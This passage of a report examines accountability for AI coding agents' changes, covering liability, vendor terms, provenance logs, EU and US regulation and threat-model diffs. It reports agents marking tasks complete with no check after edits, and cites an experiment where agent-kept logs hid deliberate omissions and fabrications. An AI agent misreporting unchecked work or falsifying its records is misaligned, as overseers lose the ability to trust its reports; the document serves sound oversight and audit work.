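The argument for holding the deploying organisation responsible is that it chose the agent, set its permissions, can switch it off and profits from the service. It also knows what its data are worth and what its customers expect. But it cannot inspect the model or correct its behaviour, and a small company has little power to negotiate with a large vendor.

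Others would hold the person who gave the instruction responsible, because that person knows the purpose of the change and might give careless instructions if they faced no consequences. But that person may have had little control over what the agent did. Farrag and Saber cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. It seems fairer to hold people responsible only for what they asked for, unless they also promised to check the code.

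Only the vendor can correct a fault in the agent for every customer at once, and it can spread the cost of failures through its prices. But it doesn't know each customer's unwritten requirements, and it can't control a customer who turns off every gate. Its case for refusing liability is weaker when it also sells the tool that checks the agent's changes. Farrag and Saber describe a Cursor product that approves pull requests whose risk is below a threshold the customer sets once. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators can let its review agent approve changes too, although the option is off by default.

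The argument for making the maintainer of an open-source component answer for it is that one repair at the source protects everyone who uses it. But many maintainers are unpaid volunteers, and common open-source licences provide the code without warranty. The maintainer may not know that the retailer exists, since an agent may have added the component without any person choosing it. The retailer can replace the component, repair its own copy or pay for maintenance.

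The deploying organisation is the strongest candidate to answer first to its customers, because it controls the goals, permissions, gates and stop controls. Answering first need not stop it from recovering some of its losses from a vendor whose product failed in a way the organisation could not have detected, but vendors' standard terms leave little room for this.

### What vendors' terms provide

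*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The documents consistently gave users rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness and legality. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) looked at generative AI services more widely and found that users, not providers, were liable for outputs under every set of terms it examined.

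Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose, including whether they need human review, and is responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic provides outputs "as is". It will defend customers against claims that authorised use or outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, but this does not cover security failures. For other losses, Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes liability for lost profits and lost data. A customer that paid $50,000 in that period and lost $2 million in a breach could recover at most $50,000 under the contract.

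Cursor's *Terms of Service* make the user "solely responsible" for the effects of code that the product runs automatically, and for having safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service*, which cover the agent Devin, make the customer responsible for all uses of the service. Some vendors offer large customers more protection. Treude found that OpenAI indemnifies enterprise customers against some claims over outputs, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

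Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate output before using it. They found no such express duty in three documents that apply to customers with volume licences. Those customers may still have duties under general law, and statutes can impose duties regardless of the contract.

None of the 18 policy documents that Farrag and Saber searched assigns responsibility for particular steps, such as approving or merging a change. A company that wants the vendor to answer for an automated approval would have to negotiate that separately.

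### What a provenance record contains

A company can hold anyone to these arrangements only if it can reconstruct what happened. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, called for provenance standards that track models, prompts and datasets, because existing security frameworks assume human coders and clear accountability. A provenance record for a code change identifies the agent, model, instruction and people behind it, and makes later tampering detectable.

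Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, describe a prototype built at Intel that turns a coding agent's transcripts into such a record. They want it to answer four questions about any change:

- **Accountability:** which agent, session and model produced this version of the file, and on whose instruction?
- **Assurance:** what independent evidence shows that the change works, and is that evidence newer than the change?
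- **Auditability:** can anyone show that the record is complete and unaltered, and replay the circumstances of the decision?
- **Containment:** did sensitive data enter the record or leave the machine?

Each event in the record has the following fields.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Identifier and type | A unique label and the kind of event, such as an edit, a check or a task update |
| Source and position | The transcript the event came from, and where in it |
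| Time | A clock reading and a counter that helps put events in order |
| Evidence class | For example, whether Soei observed the event or the agent merely reported it |
| Acknowledgement | Whether a requested action succeeded, failed or never finished |
| Subject | The session and the files concerned, with file paths disguised |
| Policy | What Soei removed or disguised for privacy |
| Previous hash and hash | The links that make tampering detectable |

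The acknowledgement field prevents the log from showing failed edits as made. Of the edit requests that Khan and Kumar studied, 1.1% never succeeded, and a log of requests alone would have missed these failures.

The published sample events have no fields for the AI model, the person who gave the instruction or the approver. A company would need to add these fields, along with one for what the approver promised by approving the change. *Mandato* (2026) offers a way to record authority in which each log entry refers to the exact version of the signed permission that the system applied to the agent's action.

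### How a hash chain works, and what it misses

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. In Soei's log, the hash of event *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the event, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data together. If someone changes event 40 from "failed" to "succeeded", its stored hash no longer matches. If they recalculate that hash, event 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

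Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from event 40 onwards. The operator can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to an outside party, because a rewritten log will not match the outside copy. *Hearsay* (2026) does not count a log as independently checkable if only the software that wrote it has signed it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises a similar objection to Amazon's cloud activity logs, whose integrity checks rely on trusting Amazon and so don't help a customer in a dispute with Amazon.

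A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. When the agent's own software kept the log, a hash chain over it flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Soei runs separately from the agent, but its prototype relies on the agent product's transcripts, so it would miss any action they leave out.

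### How often nobody checked the last edit

Khan and Kumar ran the prototype on 45 real sessions of one developer using GitHub Copilot between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each lasting from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes. They counted an episode as unverified if no independent check ran after the last edit. Running tests or just the changed program counted as a check.

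Their rules labelled 25.1% of these episodes as unverified. After checking samples by hand and correcting for labelling errors, they estimated the share at 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as complete after editing files, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the mark.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Soei cannot detect tests that the developer ran outside the agent, so some of these episodes may have had a check. But the prototype records only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so some "verified" code may have failed its tests. The developer was also one of the two people who ran the study. The study is good evidence that agents sometimes hand back unchecked code in ordinary work, but other teams' rates could be very different.

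Transcripts from 16 of the 45 sessions contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys, and agents had repeated some of them in messages and commands. A company that archives every transcript may therefore be storing credentials that an attacker could steal. Soei removes message text and commands before it saves an event, and Khan and Kumar found no strings that looked like credentials in its log.

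### Signed build attestations

Customers run the program that the build pipeline produces from the code, so the company also needs evidence linking that program to the code. A build attestation is a signed statement about how a particular file was made, with a hash to identify the file.

With in-toto, a project's owner signs a list of the steps in the pipeline and who may perform each one. Each step produces a signed record of the hashes of its input and output files. Anyone checking the result can confirm that the right parties performed the steps and that the files did not change between them.

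SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines a format for build records and levels of protection for them. At build level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps. Without that protection, an agent that can edit the build configuration might reach the key and sign a false record.

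Farrag and Saber point out that these systems establish that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change. The retailer's faulty invoice page could have a valid attestation. Khan and Kumar plan to export Soei's evidence in a similar form but have not built this yet.

### Shared accounts, missing labels and empty approvals

An intact record can still name the wrong party. Farrag and Saber found that Claude Code posts replies to code reviewers under the user's own GitHub account, and only a label in the text marks them as the agent's. Cursor's automations run with the permissions of the person who set them up or with a service account that the team shares. If three agents and two people use one account, no one can tell from the account name in the log which of them acted. Each agent therefore needs its own account, and each session needs its own short-lived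 credential.

Labels that mark commits as an agent's work are easy to lose. Claude Code adds a line naming the model as co-author by default, but users can turn off all such attribution in its settings. Farrag and Saber found no standard label for agents' work in GitHub's or the Git project's documentation. Copilot cloud agent leaves better evidence because it signs its commits as their author, lists the person who assigned the task as co-author and links to the session log. A company can set its gate to reject any agent's commit that lacks this information, but the gate will not detect an agent's work that a developer submits under their own name.

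An approval may mean only that someone clicked a button, without reading the code. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or just commented. They also cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who examined 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Of those that were merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction at all, though someone may still have read the code without leaving a trace.

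GitHub keeps these log entries for 180 days, although vulnerabilities in open-source software typically stay hidden for years. By the time someone finds a flaw, the pull request may still show who approved the change, but the audit entry will usually be gone. A company that wants to trace old flaws needs to copy the log to its own storage and keep it for years.

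## Legal duties for a product that keeps changing

Under European Union (EU) product law, most of a company's statutory duties begin when it first supplies a product on the EU market, which lawyers call placing it on the market. That date is easy to find for a toaster, but for a program that agents change 150 times a week, the law needs a rule for when a changed product counts as a new one.

### When an update makes a new product

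The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. It has required manufacturers to report attacks since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing from September, still gives that date.

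Before placing a product on the market, a manufacturer must assess its security risks, show that it meets the Act's essential requirements (a conformity assessment) and sign a declaration. Makers of ordinary software can do the conformity assessment themselves, but makers of firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside body to do it.

Under the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a company must repeat the conformity assessment after a software update only if the update is a "substantial modification", which makes the program a new product. In the draft's example, a company first offers version 1.0.0 of a program on 1 January 2028 and releases version 1.0.1 two weeks later. If the update is not a substantial modification, both versions count as placed on the market on 1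 January.

A substantial modification is a change to a product already on the market that affects its compliance with the essential security requirements, or that alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, give examples. Repairing a known vulnerability is usually not a substantial modification, and neither is adding icons or another language. A new feature may well be one, because features tend to give attackers more ways in.

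The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, although Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the authorities to use it to interpret the Act consistently. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the final version adds that even a security update can be a substantial modification if it creates risks that the original assessment did not foresee, for instance by changing where data flows or adding an interface that outsiders can reach. *The new CRA guidance in practice*, by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, warns that neither the version number nor the amount of changed code determines whether a modification is substantial. Even a small export of diagnostic data could matter, so the consultancy recommends reviewing security-relevant changes before each release.

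Manufacturers can plan for some changes in advance. If the first risk assessment already covers a certain kind of data export and the protections it needs, adding an export of that kind later is less likely to count as a substantial modification. But no authority has approved the plan, and one may later disagree with it.

Whether a change is a substantial modification depends on what it does, but a manufacturer may know only what it was meant to do. The agent that sped up the retailer's invoice page also removed an access check. If the retailer had been selling that program, the edit would have broken the requirement to prevent unauthorised access. Under a literal reading of the definition, the edit would then be a substantial modification, even though nobody noticed it. A manufacturer would argue that it was an ordinary flaw, to be repaired under the rules on vulnerabilities. This reading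 seems more workable, because otherwise every serious bug would legally create a new product.

### Repairing flaws and reporting attacks

A manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which lasts at least five years unless people will use the product for less time. It must list the product's components, test security regularly, repair vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates, normally for free.

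Some of these rules suit fast-changing software better than others. A manufacturer that has released several substantially modified versions can limit its repairs to the latest one, provided users can move to it without paying for the upgrade or new equipment. But it must keep every security update available for at least ten years, or about 520 updates if it issues one a week. Where technically feasible, it must also supply security updates separately from new features, so an agent that repairs a flaw and adds a feature in the same change makes compliance harder.

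A manufacturer must report two kinds of event to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as one that could expose sensitive data or let malicious code run. The manufacturer must also tell affected users of either.

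| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. When ENISA's reporting platform opened in September, it did not record that moment, so a company needs its own records to show when it became aware.

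The reporting duty also covers products placed on the market before 11 December 2027. The Act's other requirements apply to those products only if they undergo a substantial modification on or after that date. A company selling a program today could therefore avoid most of the Act's requirements for that program by making only minor changes, but this will be difficult if its agents keep adding features.

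### Who becomes the manufacturer

An importer or distributor that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties. So does anyone else who substantially modifies it and then makes it available on the market, which means supplying it to others in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. If the change affects the security of the whole product, these duties cover the whole product. Otherwise, they cover only the part that changed, and, as Addleshaw Goddard explains, the original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest.

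Only natural and legal persons can hold these duties, and a coding agent is neither. If an agent makes the modification, the duties fall on the person or company that used it.

### Compensation for defective software

Public authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, while people harmed by a product can claim compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

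Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, as the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a claimant prove that a product was defective.

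Software is a product under the Directive, even if people use it only through the cloud. Its developer counts as the manufacturer, and so does the provider of an AI system, according to a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A company that sells a coding agent could therefore be liable for defects in the agent itself.

Manufacturers have long been able to avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This would be an easy defence for software that changes daily. Article 11(2) of the new Directive removes it if the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer controls changes that it makes, authorises or consents to. It also has control if it can supply updates, so a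 vendor that could have released a fix but did not may be liable.

Lawyers describe this exception in different ways. Article 11(2) mentions only the defence that the defect arose later, but Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, applies the exception to a different defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. If the exception covers only the defence that Article 11(2) mentions, a vendor hit by an entirely new kind of attack could still argue that nobody could have known of the weakness while the product was under its control.

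A manufacturer cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract, but the Directive covers only some losses. Companies cannot claim. Individuals can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property, including property they use both privately and for work (Cuatrecasas, *New directive on liability for defective products*, 2024). They can also claim if a defect destroys or corrupts data that they don't use professionally. A data leak alone is not a covered loss.

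### An invoicing program with a leaking export

Suppose that in 2028 a vendor sells an invoicing program that customers install on their own servers. One customer, a furniture wholesaler, asks its own coding agent to add a nightly export of all invoices for its accountant. The agent puts the file at a web address that requires no login, and a criminal downloads the records of 10,000 buyers.

The export sends data out through a new interface, so it is probably a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act. But the wholesaler uses the altered program only in its own business and has not supplied it to anyone, so it does not have a manufacturer's duties under the Act. If it had also given the program to its franchise shops, it would probably be the manufacturer of the whole altered program, because the export exposes every invoice. It would have needed a conformity assessment before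 supplying the program, and it would have 24 hours to report the attack.

The vendor is still the manufacturer of the program it sold. If the flaw is only in the export, the vendor has no vulnerability to repair. But if the agent's account was supposed to see only last month's invoices and the vendor's program ignored that limit, the program contains a vulnerability that someone has exploited. Once the vendor knows this, it must report the vulnerability within 24 hours and repair it without delay.

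Because the wholesaler is a company, it cannot claim from the vendor under the Product Liability Directive. It has to rely on its contract, which may cap the vendor's liability. A private buyer could claim for a diagnosed psychological illness, for example, but would have to show that the leak caused it. Most buyers would do better to claim against the wholesaler under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. That law also normally requires the wholesaler to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

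If the Directive does cover a buyer's loss, the vendor is liable for harm caused by a defect in its own program, and the criminal's role does not reduce that liability. The wholesaler may also be liable, because the Directive treats as a manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

Small changes in the facts lead to different answers.

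| If | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wholesaler uses the altered program | The wholesaler has no manufacturer's duties | The wholesaler may still count as a manufacturer |
| The vendor adopts the export and ships it to customers | The vendor answers for the export | The export is within the vendor's control |
| Customers use the program only through a browser | The Act does not apply, unless the program supports another product that it covers | The program is still a product |
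| The vendor first sold the program in 2025 and has made only minor changes | The vendor has only the reporting duty | The 1985 directive probably applies |

Several of these answers are debatable, and no court has yet applied the new rules to such a case. The wholesaler's lawyer could argue that running an altered copy of a program already on the market does not put a new product into service. A buyer's lawyer could answer that a substantial modification makes the copy a new product, which the wholesaler was the first to use.

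They could also disagree about whether the vendor consented to the export. Under one of the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making it technically possible to connect other software. It is less clear whether a vendor consents if it advertises its program as ready for customers' agents and publishes a template for exports.

The vendor's reporting duty is uncertain too, even if its own code was sound. A cautious lawyer might report a severe incident because the program failed to keep invoices confidential. Another might object that the failure occurred in a copy the vendor no longer controlled.

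Both companies would need provenance records to show which agent added the export and on whose instruction. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court will presume the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

### Open-source maintainers and in-house software

The Cyber Resilience Act places no duties on a programmer who contributes to an open-source project that someone else is responsible for, or on a maintainer who publishes a component without making money from it. Regular releases alone do not make the activity commercial, so the maintainer's legal position should not change merely because an agent starts releasing updates every day. It can change if the maintainer charges for the software, sells support for more than it costs to provide, or seeks donations to make a profit.

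Foundations and companies that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use are "stewards" under the Act. They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop, but the authorities cannot fine them.

A manufacturer that builds an open-source component into its product must check the component with due diligence, fix any vulnerability it finds, tell the maintainer and share the fix. These duties apply even if an agent added the component without anyone noticing. The Product Liability Directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but if a flaw in such a component makes a commercial product defective, the injured person can claim from the company that sold the product.

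The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover software that a company writes and uses only in-house, because the company does not supply it to anyone. If the retailer offers its customers a phone app that needs the invoicing service to work, the service becomes part of a product that the Act covers, even if nobody has edited the service. The Product Liability Directive goes further by defining a manufacturer to include a company that develops a product for its own use.

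### Approving changes in advance

Under the EU rules, manufacturers of ordinary software judge each change themselves. Two US schemes settle more of the question before the change happens.

When a manufacturer asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a medical device that contains AI, it can also submit a plan for changing the device later (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application for each one, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr.

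For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The plan would not cover extending the software to detect tumours. A seller of invoicing software cannot apply to the FDA, but it could write a similar plan for its own agents. Such a plan would work better for narrow jobs with known tests, such as replacing a component with a patched version, than for open-ended requests for new features.

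FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying the security of cloud services, relies more on notification than on approval. Providers used to need the government's approval before making significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced a notification process that providers could choose instead. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), this process becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027 for services that hold a certification, with a grace period until 1 June for those on the older certification route, Rev5. Providers sort significant changes into four types.

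| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle | No notice |
| Adaptive | An unusually large improvement to a feature | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI function that affects federal customers' data in a different way | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days of finishing and of verifying the change |
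| Certification class | A move to a different security class | Obtain a new assessment |

Routine changes can be fully automated, which suits coding agents. A transformative change must wait at least six weeks. Agents making 150 changes a week would make about 900 other changes in that time. In an emergency, the provider can make the change first and send the notices afterwards. Each notice must include an analysis of the change's impact and the name and title of the person who approved it. The provider must also keep records of how it classified its changes.

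Much depends on that classification, which the provider makes itself, one change at a time. Suppose an agent adds a data export in January, a nightly schedule in February and a public download link in March. Each change might pass as routine, although together they publish customers' records every night. Comparing March's version with the one the assessor last examined would show a new route for data to leave the service, which a comparison with February's version would show only as a new link.

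## Keeping the product's threat model current

To compare the current version of a service with the one an assessor last examined, a company needs a record of what the assessor accepted. The old source code is a poor record because agents may have changed thousands of lines since then, most of them irrelevant to security. A threat model is much shorter. It describes what a system protects, who might attack it and how, and what stops them. A company that keeps the threat model of each approved version can compare threat models instead of code.

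### Building a threat model

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the usual method. The retailer from the earlier examples could apply the method to its invoicing service as follows.

1. List what needs protection. The service holds customers' names, addresses and purchases. The retailer also needs the invoices to be correct and the page to stay available.
2. Draw the data flows. A data flow diagram shows outside parties such as customers, the processes that handle data, the places that store it, and arrows for the data moving between them. Each arrow has a label for the type of data.
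3. Mark the trust boundaries, the lines where data or control passes between parts that the retailer trusts to different degrees. One runs between a customer's browser and the retailer's servers. The servers should check who is calling and treat whatever arrives as untrusted.
4. Find threats by asking, for each element of the diagram, what an attacker could do to it.
5. Choose a defence for each serious threat, give someone the task of building it, and test that it works.
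6. Record the assumptions, for example that the cloud provider is trustworthy, and consider what would happen if they were false.

For the fourth step, many teams use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. In *Continuous Threat Modeling*, Tarandach (2025) traces it to a 1999 document by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the invoicing service |
|---|---|---|
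| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief logs in with a customer's stolen password |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone replaces the bank account number on an invoice |
| Repudiation | Denying an action afterwards | A customer denies placing an order, and no log can settle it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not have it | A customer reads someone else's invoice |
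| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A flood of requests stops the page from loading |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers the attacker should not have | A customer reaches the page where staff issue refunds |

STRIDE gives beginners somewhere to start, but Microsoft warns that it may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" would reveal. Tarandach, a security architect, tells developers not to try to think like hackers and gives them lists of subjects to ask about instead. With either approach, the result depends on who takes part and how well they know the system.

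### Continuous threat modelling and models kept as code

Teams have traditionally done threat modeling once, during design. *ThreatForest* (2026) puts a typical session at 90 to 120 minutes with people from several teams, and most sizable systems need more than one. If the retailer held a two-hour meeting of four people for each of its agents' 150 weekly changes, the meetings would occupy 30 people full-time.

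Tarandach introduced continuous threat modelling at the design software company Autodesk in 2018 as a lighter alternative. A team first builds a baseline model together and appoints one or more curators to maintain it. Developers then consider whether each "story", a short description of a feature they are about to build, affects security. If it does, they either fix the problem and record it or file a ticket for a curator. Some product teams still found this too much work.

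The method relies on a developer noticing that a story matters, which may never happen with coding agents. Christian Frichot of threatcl, a threat-modelling project, points out that an agent often picks the library, the location of a new endpoint or the way to handle errors without anyone noticing that it made a decision.

Other developers began keeping threat models in files that programs can read. With pytm, a developer describes the components and data flows in a short Python file, and the program draws the diagram and applies rules to list possible threats. Threatspec builds a model by scanning a project's source files, and we45's *ThreatPlaybook* combines "Threat Modeling as Code" with automated security tests. A pytm file can be stored in the same repository as the product, so each version of the product has its own version of the model. But if an agent adds a data flow to the product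 and nobody edits the file, comparing the two versions of the model will show no difference.

### From a changed program to a short list of differences

In *Detecting Security Posture Drift in AI-Driven Software Development via Continuous Threat Modeling*, a talk at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Ravindra proposes deriving threat models automatically from a product's code, infrastructure and configuration, then comparing them over time. The resulting threat-model diff shows changes between two versions in trust boundaries, privileges, flows of sensitive data and the attack surface (the points where an outsider can try to get in or get data out).

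The talk's abstract mentions real examples of AI-assisted changes that altered a system's security without adding a conventional vulnerability. It reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how many such changes the method catches or how many false alarms it raises.

If *T*₀ is the set of facts in the last approved model and *T*₁ the set in the new one, the diff has two parts:

added = *T*₁ \ *T*₀ and removed = *T*₀ \ *T*₁,

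where \ means "in the first set but not in the second". The removed facts matter too, because one of them might be a login check.

For software that changes hourly, the procedure could run as follows.

1. After each change, a program extracts the components, data flows, permissions and security checks from the code, the infrastructure files and the configuration in force.
2. It groups the components into trust zones and gives each a stable identifier, so that renaming a component does not look like adding one.
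3. It compares the new model with the last one that a person approved.
4. Written rules sort the differences into those that need a person and those that do not.
5. The service's owner receives the relevant differences, with links to the lines of code behind them.
6. The owner approves the change, rejects it or asks for a narrower one. Only an approval replaces the old baseline.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately. *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java* (Schneider and Scandariato, 2023) describes a tool that searches code and configuration files for telltale keywords and uses the matches to draw a data flow diagram. On open-source test applications, 93% of the items it reported were correct, and it found 85% of the items that belonged in the diagram. It took less than five seconds on average and linked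 each item to the code behind it.

Network traffic shows some of what a program actually does, out of everything its code would allow. Pecka, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automated Threat Modeling of Cloud-Based Systems Through Extracting Software Architecture*, combine configuration with observed traffic. Their method graphs a system's components and the observed connections between them, then flags connections that no access policy permits and gives extra scrutiny to those that cross a trust boundary. The researchers planted 17 types of threat in a system of eight components. The method found all 17, while six existing scanners on their default settings found between one and eight. A scan took between half a minute and just over three minutes, fast enough for hourly changes. But the researchers chose both the threats and the detection rules, so the perfect score is weak evidence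 that the method would find threats they did not have in mind. Observed traffic also won't include a connection that is rarely used, such as a monthly export, until it has run.

*Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that models can be kept current while agents change the code. Davis spent about 20 weeks building a document-accessibility system with coding agents, which made roughly 200 commits a day. Over nine stages of modelling, the share of the implementation that no model covered fell from 56% to 7.89%. Automated checks caught six cases of one known kind of mismatch between model and code, and none recurred over the next 56 features. The study looked at engineering models in general, not just threat models, and it covers only one project, built by its lead author. The effort was also large, as the tests, models, documentation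 and other supporting material grew to about three times the size of the product's code.

### A daily export to a courier

The retailer delivers its parcels through an outside courier. Its software writes a daily parcel count to a cloud storage folder that the two companies share, so that the courier can send enough vans. Ana, who owns the service, now asks for the courier to receive delivery details automatically.

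A coding agent writes an export job that runs at six every evening and saves its output in a shared folder. The agent gives the job's account permission to read the customer table. The tests pass because the file arrives on time and includes every address the courier needs. The scanner finds no stored password and no database query that an attacker could alter, so it passes the change too.

A clean scan is weak evidence that code is secure. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the working AI-written programs in its benchmarks, although 62% to 87% of those programs failed at least one security test.

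The pipeline then derives a new threat model and compares it with the approved one.

| | Last approved model | Model after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Invoice page, parcel counter, customer table, shared folder | The same, plus the export job |
| Flows to the courier | Daily parcel count | Daily parcel count and the records of all 200,000 customers |
| Permissions | The invoice page reads the customer table; the parcel counter writes to the shared folder | The same, plus the export job reads the whole customer table and writes to the shared folder |
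| Personal data crossing the boundary with the courier | None | Names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth |
| Assumption | The shared folder never holds personal data | No longer true |

The diff therefore contains a new data flow, a new permission and a boundary that personal data cross for the first time. The pipeline holds the change and sends these differences to Ana.

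*Continuous TRAIL* (2025), a guide by the security consultancy Trail of Bits to maintaining threat models, suggests asking whether each new connection breaks an earlier assumption, whether it crosses a trust boundary and, if so, what controls are in place, and whether it lets anyone reach data they could not reach before. The export breaks the assumption about the folder, and its only control is the folder's login. The courier's staff can now read every customer's record, as can anyone who steals one of their passwords.

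Ana also applies STRIDE to the new flow. Information disclosure is the obvious threat. Tampering is possible too, because the courier's staff can edit files in the shared folder and could change an address to divert a parcel. The folder keeps no access log, so an employee who copied the file could deny it.

Ana rejects the change, but the courier still needs the name, address and phone number for each of the next day's deliveries, about 600 a day. She asks for an export with only those fields, from an account that can read nothing else. It must go to a separate folder that the courier can read but not edit, with an access log and automatic deletion of each export after seven days. The folder will then hold about 4,200 delivery records at a time instead of the details of 200,000 customers.

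The agent revises its work. The new diff still shows a flow, a permission and a crossed boundary, but each is much smaller. Ana checks that the contract limits how the courier may use the data, then approves the model and records her reasons. She keeps the assumption about the old folder and adds one about the new folder's contents. The revised model becomes the baseline for later comparisons, but the release still has to pass the retailer's other gates.

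### Which differences should reach a person

Trail of Bits recommends keeping a current list of the connections between trust zones, but not of every connection between individual components. The retailer could use this distinction to divide its 150 weekly changes. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Difference in the model | Response | Changes a week | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flow or type of data across a trust boundary, new outside party, wider permission, weaker or missing check, or broken assumption | The owner reviews it before release | 7 | 40 |
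| New component or flow inside one trust zone | The owner reads a weekly list | 13 | 5 |
| None, for example after a change to wording or layout | No review, except for a random sample of five | 130 | 10 for each one sampled |

This takes about six and a half hours a week. Giving the second group a full review before release would add more than seven and a half hours. The retailer saves that time but accepts that a badly placed component may run for up to a week before Ana sees it. Reading all 130 changes in the last group as well would bring the total to about 27 hours, and a tired reviewer might then approve the courier export without noticing it.

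The random sample has only a 4% chance of including any particular change that the filter wrongly let through. Over a year, though, it covers 260 changes, which is enough to show whether such errors are common.

Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, measured a similar trade-off with tfdrift, a tool that sorts differences between a company's declared and actual cloud settings into four levels of severity. It rates changes to access and network rules as critical and changes to labels and descriptions as low. Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes in a test environment, eight of which affected security. Showing operators only the top two levels reduced the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes (87.5%, although the paper gives 94%). The filter missed a change to the software environment a cloud function ran in, because its rules rated such changes as medium. Because the test had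 only eight security changes, the miss rate elsewhere could be much higher or lower.

Companies also cannot take their thresholds from rules written for another purpose. FedRAMP, for example, counts updating firewall rules as a routine change that needs no notice, while Tfdrift gives changes to network access its highest severity rating. Both choices can be reasonable, since a customer does not need an email about every firewall update. But a provider that also used FedRAMP's categories to decide which changes to review internally could miss one that exposes a system to the internet.

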